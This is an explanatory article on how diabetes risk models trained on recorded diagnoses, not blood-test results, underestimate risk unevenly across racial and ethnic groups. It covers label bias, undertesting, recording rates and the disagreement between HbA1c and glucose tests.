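# Training diabetes risk models on doctors' diagnoses: how it biases scores against minority patients and how to detect it

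## Diabetes screening and what a risk model is trained to predict

A diabetes risk model uses facts about a person, such as age and weight, to estimate the probability that they have diabetes. Doctors can use that probability to decide whom to offer a blood test. Developers build the model with data from many people whose diabetes status is already recorded, usually from either a doctor's diagnosis or a blood test. These two sources often disagree because many people with diabetes have never been diagnosed. The proportion of people with diabetes who are undiagnosed also differs between racial and ethnic groups, and a model trained on diagnoses reproduces that difference in its scores.

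### The disease and its blood tests

The hormone insulin moves sugar from the blood into cells. In type 2 diabetes, which makes up 90–95% of all diabetes, the body usually responds poorly to insulin and the pancreas gradually stops making enough to compensate, so sugar builds up in the blood. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025), part of its care standards for 2026, the disease frequently goes undiagnosed for many years. This is because blood sugar rises slowly, and people in the early stages may not have symptoms that would prompt them to see a doctor, such as blurred vision, dehydration or unexplained weight loss. Untreated high blood sugar still raises the risk of damage to blood vessels. Diabetes is the leading cause of kidney failure and of new blindness among US adults.

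The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), a US government agency, estimates how many people have undiagnosed diabetes by asking a national sample about past diagnoses and then testing their blood. NCHS's *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (2024) estimates that 15.8% of US adults had diabetes between August 2021 and August 2023. Of all adults, 11.3% had diagnosed diabetes and 4.5% had undiagnosed diabetes, so more than a quarter of those with the disease had no diagnosis.

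Doctors diagnose diabetes with three main blood tests. Each has a cut-off for diabetes and a lower range for prediabetes, the intermediate state that often comes before it.

| Test | What it measures | Prediabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | Average blood sugar over the past two to three months | 5.7–6.4% | 6.5% or more |
| Fasting glucose | Blood sugar after at least eight hours without food | 100–125 mg/dL | 126 mg/dL or more |
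| Two-hour glucose | Blood sugar two hours after a drink containing 75 g of glucose | 140–199 mg/dL | 200 mg/dL or more |

To diagnose diabetes, the American Diabetes Association asks for two abnormal results, either from different tests or from the same test on two occasions, unless the person has clear symptoms and very high blood sugar. The tests also identify somewhat different people as having diabetes, so the choice of test matters a good deal when one of them is used to define who truly has it.

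### Who gets the offer of a test

Screening means testing people who have no symptoms. The US Preventive Services Task Force is a volunteer panel of experts whose grades determine which preventive services most insurers must cover at no cost to the patient. Its *Screening for Prediabetes and Type 2 Diabetes* (2021) recommends testing adults aged 35 to 70 whose body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is 25 or more. It suggests that doctors consider starting earlier in groups where diabetes is more common, including Black, Hispanic and American Indian people. For Asian Americans it suggests a BMI cut-off of 23, because differences in body fat mean that the usual cut-offs understate their risk. The panel considers it reasonable to retest people with normal results every three years, though the evidence on timing is limited.

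That rule still stands. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members to key health committee* (2026) reported the appointments in September, after several of the panel's meetings had been cancelled or postponed. The panel met on November 19 and 20, its first session on recommendations since March 2025. The first day's drafts concerned cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression, not diabetes, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026).

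The American Diabetes Association's testing criteria cover more people. It advises considering a test for adults of any age who have a BMI of at least 25, or 23 for people of Asian ancestry, and at least one other risk factor. These risk factors include high blood pressure, inactivity, a parent or sibling with diabetes, and African American, Latino, Native American or Asian American background. An Asian American adult with a BMI of 23 therefore already qualifies, because ancestry counts as the other risk factor. The association recommends that everyone else start testing at 35, whatever their weight. It also recommends assessing people's risk factors or using a validated risk calculator before deciding on a blood test, and a risk model can be used in ordinary care at this step.

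The evidence on how much a missed test harms a person is weaker than the firm guidance might suggest. The US Preventive Services Task Force found two randomised trials of screening, with about 25,000 participants in total. Neither showed fewer deaths over roughly ten years, though that may be too short a time to see a benefit. The case for screening rests mostly on the benefits of treatment after a diagnosis. In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study, intensive control of blood sugar in newly diagnosed patients cut deaths from all causes by 13% over 20 years. For people with prediabetes, lifestyle programmes reduced progression to diabetes by 22% across 23 trials. An earlier diagnosis probably helps, but the benefit can take a decade or two to appear.

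### From age and weight to a probability

The guidelines apply cut-offs to a few facts at a time. A risk model combines the facts into one number. A common form, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight, adds everything up to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The result lies between 0 and 1 for any value of *z*. In an invented model where *z* = −8 + 0.05 × age + 0.1 × BMI, a 50-year-old with a BMI of 30 gets *z* = −2.5, which converts to a risk of 7.6%. A 30-year-old with a BMI of 22 gets *z* = −4.3, a risk of 1.3%. A computer searches for the weights that best fit the people whose answers are already on file. More elaborate models replace the sum with a more flexible formula, but they depend just as heavily on those answers.

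To decide whom to test, a clinic needs a screening threshold, the predicted risk above which it offers a blood test. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses 1.5%, a figure from earlier work by Aggarwal and colleagues on when the benefits of a test typically outweigh its drawbacks. This threshold is low enough that about 85% of the adults in the paper's sample were above it.

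A threshold of 1.5% makes sense only if about 1.5% of people with that score have diabetes. A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies in this way. It can be calibrated for the population as a whole but not within groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues fitted a model to survey data on 18,000 adults, using only age and BMI as predictors, and calculated scores for hypothetical patients. A 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 scored 1.15%, too low for a test, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. A 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 scored 1.9%, although the true rate for such patients was 1.3%.

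(With no other risk history, the Asian patient would fall outside both sets of guidelines too, being too young and too thin. The White patient would qualify under the American Diabetes Association's rule and not under the Task Force's.)

Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs removed the error. Some people object to this because they think it encourages belief in inherent biological differences between races, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take the objection seriously. The fix also works only if the training data correctly records who has diabetes.

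### When the answers on file are wrong

A model's label is the recorded outcome it learns to predict. If the label comes from blood tests, a person with an HbA1c of 7.1% counts as a "yes" and a person at 5.4% as a "no". Often the outcome developers care about is not on file, so they use a proxy label, which is a recorded outcome that stands in for it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives an example from criminal courts. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police arrested the person again.

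A doctor's diagnosis is a proxy label for diabetes, because it is positive only if the person has the disease and someone has tested for it. The difference between diagnosed diabetes and diabetes itself is easy to overlook. For example, the Task Force's statement puts the prevalence of diabetes at 13% of all US adults, then gives rates of 7.5% for White people, 9.2% for Asian people, 11.7% for Black people, 12.5% for Hispanic people and 14.7% for American Indians and Alaska Natives. These figures cannot all measure the same thing, because White adults are the majority and the group rates therefore average closer to 9% than 13%. The group rates almost certainly count only diagnosed diabetes, so they probably misstate the gaps between groups in the disease itself.

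A proxy that misses cases at random in every group would be a nuisance. Label bias is the more troublesome case, in which the mismatch varies systematically with who the person is. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, write the recorded label as Ỹ, the outcome of interest as Y\* and group membership as G, and say that the label is biased if, for some group g₀,

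P(Y\* = Ỹ | G = g₀) ≠ P(Y\* = Ỹ | G ≠ g₀)

Under this definition, label bias means that the label is correct more often for some groups than for others. One of their examples is the pulse oximeter, the clip that reads blood oxygen through the skin. It missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, so a model trained on its readings would learn from less accurate readings for Black patients. The definition also implies that detecting label bias requires some idea of the right answer to compare the label with.

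Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, alike in age and weight, and 100 people in each group have diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed 80 of the cases in A and 60 of those in B. A developer trains a model on the diagnoses, with group membership among the inputs, and it predicts a risk of 8% for people in A and 6% for people in B. These scores match the diagnosis rates exactly, so the model is calibrated to its label. But the true risk of diabetes is 10% in both groups, so both scores are too low, and they differ when they should be the same.

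Including group membership corrected the scores in the earlier example, but here it does harm. The model would have given everyone 7% without it. Using it lowers the score for people in B to 6%, because the model has learned that doctors diagnose them less often.

The formal definition can miss bias in a risk score. Suppose that only 50 people in group B had diabetes and doctors had diagnosed 30 of them. The label would then be wrong for 20 people in each group, so the inequality above would indicate no bias. Yet the model would understate risk by 40% in B and by 20% in A. A better measure for a risk score is the recording rate, the share of people with diabetes who have a recorded diagnosis. It is 80% in A and 60% in B in both versions of the example.

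Collecting more records with the same flaw does not fix the bias, and Li and colleagues found, in simulations and on real data, that it can make the bias worse. Adding inputs can also worsen predictions of the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that this generally happens in models linear in the added input if, with the other inputs held fixed, that input is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. Health insurance might be such an input for diabetes. Insured people see doctors more, so they are diagnosed more often, but they may be less likely to have the disease than uninsured people of the same age and weight.

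### The precedent, and the question for diabetes

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied the best-known case of label bias in medicine, a commercial tool widely used in the US health system to select patients with complex needs for extra help with their care. The tool predicted health costs, on the reasoning that sicker patients cost more. But because access to care is unequal, less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the tool therefore put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. The study's data include both spending and measures of need, and other researchers, including Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, have since used them to study how proxies affect predictions.

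A diagnosis is a much closer proxy for diabetes than medical spending is for illness. Spending differs from need even when it is recorded perfectly, whereas a diagnosis is meant to record the disease itself, and its main flaw is that some people with diabetes go undiagnosed. There is reason to expect this to happen more often in some groups than in others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point to evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related characteristics, which gives doctors fewer chances to order a test. In national survey data, they found that scores trained on diagnoses underestimated risk most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people.

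Diabetes is also easier to study this way than crime. Nobody can observe every offence, but researchers can test the blood of everyone in a sample, including people whose doctors never tested them, and count the undiagnosed cases. They can then measure what errors result from using doctors' diagnoses as the label, and which patients those errors affect.

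## Finding out which label a model learned from and how cases go missing from it

The name of a diabetes model rarely shows whether it predicts diabetes or a doctor's diagnosis of it. To find out, a reader has to check the methods section of the paper that introduced the model, usually under a heading such as "outcome" or "definitions". The reader needs to know what a person had to have on file to count as a "yes" and how everyone else became a "no". Papers tend to define a "yes" carefully but leave readers to infer what a "no" means, which can be that a blood test came back normal or that nobody ever did one.

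### Reading the outcome definition

*Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (Lagari, Farooq and colleagues, 2026) tested an image model on 39,908 adults at a Chicago medical centre, in the hope of spotting undiagnosed diabetes in people who were having an X-ray anyway. The study counted a patient as a case if their records held a diagnosis code for type 2 diabetes, an HbA1c of 6.5% or more, or a prescription for a diabetes drug. It used this fairly broad definition only to grade the model's scores. The model's developers had trained it earlier on different labels, the diagnosis categories that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, uses to adjust its payments. The diabetes category was "diabetes with chronic complications", so the model learned to recognise people whose diabetes a doctor had already coded, in many cases presumably long after it began.

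The usual measure of how well a model ranks people is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The X-ray model reached about 0.82 for Latino and White patients and 0.79 for Black patients, and Lagari and colleagues conclude that it performs comparably across groups. These figures support that conclusion only for diabetes that the health system had already found, because a patient with undiagnosed diabetes and no HbA1c on file counted as healthy. If the model correctly gave that patient a high score, the score counted as a mistake.

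Small differences in wording can also change who counts as a case. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* (Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues, 2024) counted young adults in New York as having diabetes if they had two diagnosis codes, one code plus two HbA1c results of at least 6.5%, or a diabetes drug other than metformin or acarbose. Someone with a single HbA1c of 7.0%, no code and no prescription would be a case under the Chicago rule but not the New York one, which never counts high readings as enough without a code or a drug. The New York rule makes sense for researchers who want to be sure that their cases are real, but it misses people whose doctors overlooked a high result.

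### Four kinds of label

Most labels rest on what patients report, what clinicians code, which drugs patients take, or what a blood test finds.

In the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a US telephone survey, interviewers ask people whether a health professional has ever told them that they have diabetes. Its files are public and very large, which makes them attractive for training models. *Prevalence of Cardiometabolic Diseases Among Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in Adults* (Koyama, Bullard and colleagues, 2024) used almost four million responses. But the survey includes no blood tests, so a model trained on it estimates the chance that a person would report a diagnosis. Koyama and colleagues warn that undiagnosed disease may lower the prevalence figures more in some groups than in others.

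There is some evidence against a large difference in recording rates between groups, at least among older people. *Diabetes Risk, Diagnosis, and Control* (White, Mondesir and colleagues, 2014) compared self-reports with HbA1c results in 5,594 older US adults. Of the people with diabetes, 85.9% of Black, 87.9% of Hispanic and 86.5% of White participants reported having it. These figures are probably too high for all three groups. The study counted people on diabetes drugs as having the disease, but the survey asked about drugs only after a person had reported a diagnosis, so everyone counted on that basis had already reported it. Although Black and White participants with diabetes reported it at similar rates, undiagnosed diabetes was still twice as common among Black participants (5.2% against 2.5%), because diabetes itself was about twice as common.

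Diagnosis codes are the natural label for models trained on medical records. QDiabetes, a risk calculator built on British general practice data, predicts whether a family doctor will record type 2 diabetes in the coming years. Delphi-2M, published in 2025, covers more than a thousand diseases. It learned from the order of diagnosis codes in people's histories, and it predicts which code will come next and when. Both models treat the date diabetes first appears in the record as its onset, which may be years after the person's blood sugar reached the diagnostic threshold.

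The Finnish Diabetes Risk Score (FINDRISC), a short questionnaire, is based on an even narrower label. Its developers followed adults for ten years and used a national drug register to identify those who started taking diabetes drugs. The developers therefore counted people who managed their diabetes with diet alone as not having it, along with everyone whose diabetes was undiagnosed.

The American Diabetes Association's risk test uses measured glucose as its label. The label was high fasting glucose in people without a diagnosis, and the data came from NHANES, a US survey that tests participants' blood. The model from the Atherosclerosis Risk in Communities study (ARIC), a long-running US cohort, has a mixed label that counts either a doctor's diagnosis or a high result on a glucose test. But the ARIC researchers invited participants back for that test whether or not a doctor had asked for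 one, so an undiagnosed case had a good chance of being labeled "yes".

A score trained on a narrow label can still be useful. *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay* (Young, McGovern and colleagues, 2022) tested several scores on 166,846 people without a diabetes diagnosis in UK Biobank, a large volunteer cohort. At cut-offs that required about 50 blood tests for each case found, the American Diabetes Association's risk test missed 23% of undiagnosed cases. FINDRISC, which was trained on drug treatment, missed 30%, though its Finnish origins may explain part of the difference. If a label leaves out a third of cases evenly across patients, the score still ranks patients in the same order, but every probability is a third too low. A clinic that screens patients above a 1.5% risk would then miss some people whose true risk is over that threshold.

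### From the disease to the record

For a person with diabetes to become a "yes" in medical records, they usually have to see a clinician, the clinician has to order a test, someone has to act on the abnormal result, and someone has to enter a code. Among people who have the disease, the recording rate is the product of the chances of getting through each step:

c = P(visit) × P(test | visit) × P(action | test) × P(code | action)

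Small gaps therefore compound. If 90% of people in one group get through each of the four steps, 66% end up with a code, compared with 52% in a group where 85% get through each step.

The best recent US figures on visits and testing come from *Racial and ethnic disparities in diabetes-related healthcare service use* (Song, Johnson and colleagues, 2026). It uses BRFSS survey answers from about two million adults without a diabetes diagnosis who were at risk because of their age or weight.

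| Group | Insured | Annual check-up | Regular provider | Tested for diabetes in past three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93.2% | 74.2% | 83.6% | 60.0% |
| Black | 87.2% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 61.1% |
| Hispanic | 72.7% | 65.2% | 63.1% | 57.6% |
| Asian | 92.7% | 69.8% | 79.6% | 44.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 87.7% | 69.7% | 71.8% | 57.1% |

Hispanic adults have the largest gap in access. Their rates of having insurance and having a regular provider are each about 20 percentage points lower than those of White adults. Access for Black adults is less clear. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cited evidence that Black patients see primary care doctors less often than White patients with similar health, but in this sample a larger share of Black adults than White adults reported an annual check-up. Age doesn't explain the difference, because the White adults in the sample were older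 and older people generally have more check-ups. However, people may misremember whether they had a check-up, and check-ups are only one kind of visit.

Insurance is modestly associated with diagnosis itself. In *Health Insurance Is Associated with Decreased Odds for Undiagnosed Prediabetes*, a study of 13,029 US adults, private insurance was associated with 18% lower odds of undiagnosed diabetes, though the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.67 to 0.99) barely excluded no difference. The estimate for Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, was similar but too imprecise to rule out no difference. Having a regular place for care may matter more. *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Diabetes Screening and Hyperglycemia Among US Women* looked at 496 women who had previously had diabetes in pregnancy, a strong reason for regular testing. Those without a regular place for care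 had less than half the odds of being screened (odds ratio 0.44), and women with higher incomes were more likely to have been tested.

Diabetes cases among Asian adults are missed mostly at the testing step. Asian adults reach a clinic nearly as often as White adults, but their odds of having had a diabetes test were 0.55 times as high, even after Song and colleagues adjusted for insurance, check-ups and having a regular provider. (The paper's text gives 55.3% as the share of Asian adults tested, but its table gives that as the share *not* tested, which agrees with the odds ratio.) This may be because doctors look for a BMI that many Asian patients with diabetes never reach. The adjusted odds ratios relative to White adults were 0.91 for Hispanic adults and 1.03 for Black adults, so the testing gap for these groups was small or absent.

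Screening rules can make diagnosis labels less complete for minority patients even when doctors follow them perfectly. The US Preventive Services Task Force's 2015 rule covered overweight adults aged 40 to 70. *Detecting Dysglycemia Using the 2015 United States Preventive Services Task Force Screening* studied community health centre patients and found that, among those who developed diabetes or prediabetes, the rule would have identified 54.5% of White patients, 50.3% of Black patients and 37.7% of Hispanic patients. More of the cases in the minority groups were under 40 or of normal weight. The current rule starts at 35, which should include more of the younger patients, but it still excludes those of normal weight.

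Several studies find that Black patients are tested for diabetes more often than White patients. *Prevalence of Testing for Diabetes Among US Adults With Overweight or Obesity* (Chen, Lundeen and colleagues, 2023) followed the records of 1.3 million people for three years. Doctors ordered an HbA1c or fasting glucose test for 37.0% of the Black adults and 32.4% of the White adults. But 71.4% of Black adults had a glucose reading of any kind, including those from general blood panels, compared with 74.8% of White adults. Among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, 77.3% of Black women reported screening, compared with 67.1% of White and 59.2% of Hispanic women. These data do not fit well with the idea that doctors miss diabetes in Black patients because they test them less. Black adults could still be tested too little relative to their need, because they have more diabetes.

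Patients can remain undiagnosed even after an abnormal test result. In *Prevalence and predictors of delayed clinical diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes*, a study from the US health system Kaiser Permanente, almost a third of adults with a raised HbA1c had no diagnosis a year later, although all of them had seen a clinician and had the right test. The odds of remaining undiagnosed were 35% higher for people with an earlier diagnosis of prediabetes, perhaps because another slightly high reading did not seem new. People without the diagnosis were also far less likely to start metformin, the usual first drug. Evidence on whether this failure differs by race is much more limited than the evidence on testing.

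Even when a doctor has recognised diabetes, the diagnosis code can be entered late or never. *Ethnic differences in the severity and clinical management of type 2 diabetes* reports that, in British general practice data, 5% of people with type 2 diabetes had received a diabetes drug in the year before their recorded diagnosis. These recording gaps can differ by group. *Comparison of birth certificates and hospital-based birth data on pregnancy complications* used two sets of records for births in southern California. Hospital data showed diabetes in 3.63% of White women, while birth certificates showed it in 1.54%. The certificates missed significantly more cases among Hispanic women than among White women, and the shortfall was also greater for women with public insurance than for those with private insurance.

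Some test results are recorded where a developer will not look. *HbA1c recording in patients following a first diagnosis of serious mental illness* searched the records of 21,462 psychiatric patients in London. Structured laboratory data held an HbA1c result for 19.1% of them, and adding a search of doctors' free-text notes raised that to 32.2%. The structured data were slightly less complete for White patients, with results for 56% of those who had a known result, compared with 62% for Black patients. Records scattered across several hospitals cause a similar problem. *Bias in medical AI* (Cross, Choma and Onofrey, 2024) notes that poorer patients are more likely to receive care at several institutions, and that an algorithm cannot distinguish a patient whose diagnosis code is missing from one who does not have the disease.

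### When an untested patient counts as healthy

Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, give the testing problem a formal shape. Let *y* be 1 if a patient has the disease, *t* be 1 if a clinician tests for it, and ỹ be the label. Assuming that the test is accurate,

ỹ = y if t = 1, and ỹ = 0 if t = 0

Untested patients get a negative label whether or not they have diabetes, so all the label errors are false negatives. *Disparate censorship* means that the testing rate differs between groups, P₀(t) ≠ P₁(t). If a group gets fewer tests than its risk warrants, more of its cases become false negatives, and a model trained on the labels underestimates the group's risk. If doctors then use the model to decide whom to test, they test that group less, and the next round of training data contains the same error.

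A difference in testing rates is not quite what does the damage, however, since a group with less disease needs fewer tests. The paper therefore also defines *undertesting*, which compares patients who have the same risk *r*. Group 1 is undertested relative to group 0 if

∫ max(0, P₀(t | r) − P₁(t | r)) dr > 0

Within some range of risk, patients in one group can be less likely to get a test than equally sick-looking patients in another, even when the overall testing rates are the same. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with 300 at high risk in A and 600 in B. A fifth of the high-risk people have diabetes and nobody else does. Doctors test 300 high-risk people in each group, so the testing rate is 30% in both, and the label shows 60 cases in both. But B has 120 cases, and the label marks half of them as healthy. The higher testing rates among Black adults therefore don't rule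 out undertesting compared with equally high-risk patients in other groups.

Undertesting does not always make a model rank one group less accurately than another. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens prove that no gap in AUC should arise if group membership is not an input and the groups have the same mix of measured characteristics and the same risk given those characteristics. The model then cannot distinguish the groups. The researchers consider these conditions unlikely in practice. Even a model that ranks both groups equally well can understate the risk in both.

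*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often similar Black and White patients got lab tests in emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. The study matched visits by patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and the same urgency score from the triage nurse, which left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. In Boston, White patients were 9.1 percentage points more likely to get a complete blood count before matching and 1.7 points more likely after. Among matched visits, White patients were also more likely to get a metabolic panel, which includes a glucose reading, by 1.5 points in Boston and 1.9 in Ann Arbor. Black patients were about 2 points more likely to get a test for troponin, a marker of heart damage.

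These differences are statistically significant, but they are small and run in both directions. HbA1c was not among the tests, and most people do not learn that they have diabetes in an emergency department. The study also had no independent measure of who was ill, so it could not count missed cases. Larger gaps are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) found that among patients who left emergency departments with unexplained symptoms such as chest pain, Black patients had 0.74 times the odds of White patients of getting a related scan or other test. That may reflect missed diagnoses among Black patients, unnecessary tests for White patients, or both.

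Diabetes records could contain many false negatives. Only 45.2% of the young New Yorkers studied by Conderino and colleagues had any glucose or HbA1c result on file, and most of the rest counted as free of diabetes. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* reports that patients recorded as diabetic averaged 44.9 encounters with the health system, compared with 14.3 for the others. Some of that gap exists because diabetes requires appointments. But frequent visits also give doctors more chances to record other conditions, which seems to have exaggerated the link between diabetes and asthma. The odds of diabetes were 3.01 times as high in patients with asthma as in those without it, compared with 1.23 times in a national survey. The associations with race and ethnicity were close to those in the surveys, so a model trained on these records might well distort the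 link with asthma more than the link with race.

### How long cases stay missing

UK Biobank is a rare source of data on the whole delay before diagnosis, because its staff measured HbA1c at enrolment and did not pass the results on to participants or their doctors. Young and colleagues found 1,703 people with an HbA1c of at least 6.5% and no diagnosis, then followed their medical records. Half had a diagnosis within 2.2 years. About 12% still had none at the end of follow-up, which lasted a median of 7.3 years. The study counted people as diagnosed at the first code, diabetes prescription or high blood test in their records, so the delay is mostly the wait for a test. It does not include any time between a high result and a code. A few of the 1,703 may not have had diabetes, since each had only one qualifying result and doctors normally want two.

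The delay varied with blood sugar, weight and sex. At any given time, people whose HbA1c had been 7.5% or more were being diagnosed at 2.7 times the rate of those just over the diagnostic threshold. The rate was 25% higher for people with a BMI of 30 or more than for thinner people, and 12% higher for men than for women. A label taken from these records would miss a larger share of diabetes cases in thinner people, so a model would learn to underestimate their risk. That could disadvantage Asian patients, who tend to develop diabetes at a lower BMI, even if doctors treated every ethnic group identically.

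Young and colleagues found no clear link between the delay and ethnicity or deprivation. At enrolment, the recording rate works out at about 87% for non-White participants with diabetes and 89% for White participants. But only 192 of the undiagnosed people were non-White, too few to say much about any one ethnic group. People who volunteer for medical research may also be more likely than most to see their doctors.

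### Laboratory results from routine care

Training on the HbA1c results already in the records replaces diagnoses with real measurements, but clinicians still chose whom to measure. In *New-Onset Diabetes Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography*, Jethani, Puli and colleagues (2022) wanted to estimate HbA1c from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They started with one outpatient encounter for each of about 2.5 million patients, but only 1.0% of those encounters included both an HbA1c test and an ECG.

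A developer then has to decide what to do with the untested patients. Labelling them healthy brings back disparate censorship, but dropping them can overstate risk in a group that is tested less. Suppose doctors test people in group A freely and find diabetes in 5% of them, but test people in group B only when the signs are strong and find it in 15%. A model trained only on the tested patients would estimate B's risk at three times A's, whatever the true risks are. Among screened patients in the community health centre study, the odds of abnormal blood sugar were 1.24 times as high for Black patients and 1.46 times as high for Hispanic patients as for White patients. These differences could reflect more disease, a higher threshold for testing, or both, and the test results alone cannot show which.

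Jethani and colleagues took a third approach, giving extra weight to tested patients who resembled the untested ones. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the decision to test. If a doctor ordered an HbA1c test because a patient mentioned constant thirst, and nobody recorded the thirst, the weights will be wrong.

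## Choosing the blood test that counts as the truth

A survey that tests everyone in its sample avoids the problem of doctors choosing whom to test. NHANES, the source of the national estimates of undiagnosed diabetes, does this for the US.

NHANES has used three blood tests, and they often identify different people as having diabetes. Doctors appear to miss either a larger or a smaller share of diabetes cases in Black adults than in White adults, depending on which test a researcher treats as correct.

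### Three tests on the same people

Between 2011 and 2016, NHANES measured HbA1c in almost everyone it examined. It also asked a random subset to come in the morning for fasting and two-hour glucose tests. Of the adults with no diabetes diagnosis, 5,309 had results from all three tests. Adding the 2,266 adults who reported a diagnosis brings the sample to 7,575. The percentages below are weighted to represent US adults and adjusted for age and sex. The age adjustment matters because the White adults were almost eight years older on average than the Hispanic adults.

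If one abnormal result on any of the three tests counts as diabetes, the share of cases that were undiagnosed was 32.4% in White adults, 24.8% in Black adults, 33.2% in Hispanic adults and 37.9% in Asian adults. Although this share was lowest among Black adults, undiagnosed diabetes was more common among them than among White adults (5.2% against 3.9%), because diabetes overall was much more common (20.4% against 12.1%). The prevalence of undiagnosed diabetes would matter to a health department deciding where to send testing vans, but a model developer needs the share of cases with a diagnosis, because that determines how much a score trained on diagnoses underestimates risk.

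Of the adults who had undiagnosed diabetes by at least one test, the two-hour test identified 80.4%, fasting glucose 45.1% and HbA1c only 39.2%. Among adults without a diagnosis, the tests' results also varied by group.

| Group | High HbA1c | High fasting glucose | High two-hour glucose | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| Black | 3.8% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
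| Hispanic | 4.1% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Asian | 3.7% | 4.3% | 7.4% | 8.6% |

HbA1c was in the diabetes range almost three times as often in Black adults as in White adults, while fasting glucose was high about equally often in both groups. Testing HbA1c alone would have found 59% of the undiagnosed cases among Black adults and 31% of those among White adults.

### How the recording rate changes with the test

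These figures can be turned into recording rates. Let *D* be the share of all adults in a group who report a diagnosis, and *u* the share of the remaining adults who have a high result. The recording rate is then

c = D / (D + (1 − D) × u)

Adjusted for age and sex, *D* was 8.2% for White adults, 15.4% for Black adults, 14.9% for Hispanic adults and 11.6% for Asian adults. With HbA1c as the standard, the result is 8.2 / (8.2 + 91.8 × 0.013) = 8.2 / 9.4, or 87%, for White adults and 15.4 / (15.4 + 84.6 × 0.038) = 15.4 / 18.6, or 83%, for Black adults. With all three tests together as the standard, the result for each group is 100% minus its undiagnosed share above.

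| Standard | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c alone | 87% | 83% | 81% | 78% |
| Fasting glucose alone | 82% | 90% | 81% | 75% |
| Two-hour glucose alone | 72% | 81% | 72% | 64% |
| Any of the three | 68% | 75% | 67% | 62% |

The ranking of Black and White adults depends on which test defines a case. By HbA1c, doctors had diagnosed a smaller share of cases in Black adults than in White adults. By either glucose test, or by all three tests together, they had diagnosed a larger share in Black adults than in any of the other three groups. From the same survey, an auditor would conclude that diagnosis labels miss a larger share of cases in Black patients than in White patients if they used HbA1c, and the opposite if they used fasting glucose. Asian adults had the smallest share of cases diagnosed whichever test was used.

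The sample included 138 White and 69 Black adults with undiagnosed diabetes, too few to make the reversal certain. With *D* held fixed, the 95% confidence intervals for the HbA1c results give recording rates of 83–92% for White adults and 79–87% for Black adults, which overlap. The intervals for the undiagnosed share by all three tests also overlap.

An earlier analysis also casts doubt on the order of the two groups by all three tests. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, reported that about 37% of Black adults with diabetes were undiagnosed, compared with just over 32% of White adults. It used only the 2011–2012 survey, which is also part of the 2011–2016 data. Adding the other four years reversed the order, although differences in statistical methods may have contributed. It is safer to conclude that whether doctors appear to miss a larger share of diabetes in Black adults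 than in White adults depends on the test, and that the answer is imprecise even once a test is chosen.

The broad categories also hide large differences between subgroups. Among Hispanic adults with diabetes, 56.3% of those of Cuban or Dominican origin were undiagnosed, compared with 32.8% of those of Mexican origin, but the Cuban and Dominican group included only 60 people with diabetes. Some other subgroup estimates, including those for South Asian and Southeast Asian adults, are too imprecise to count as reliable under the survey's own standards.

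Most risk models include BMI, so it is useful to compare groups at the same BMI. Asian adults had an average BMI of 24.4, compared with 29.2 for White adults. Adjusting for BMI as well as age and sex raises the estimated prevalence of diabetes in Asian adults from 19.1% to 27.0%, the highest of the four groups. Their recording rate by all three tests hardly changes, at 63% compared with 67% for White adults. But because diabetes is much more common in Asian adults at a given BMI, 10.9% of them have undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 3.9% of White adults.

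### Why HbA1c and glucose disagree

HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has sugar attached. Sugar attaches gradually over a cell's life of roughly three months, so the result depends on both how much sugar is in the blood and how long the cells survive. Of two people with the same blood sugar, the one who replaces red cells faster will usually have a lower HbA1c.

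The two glucose tests measure blood sugar directly but at different times. Fasting glucose mostly reflects how much sugar the liver releases when a person has not eaten. Two-hour glucose also depends on how well the body clears a large dose of sugar, so it can be high in someone whose fasting result is normal.

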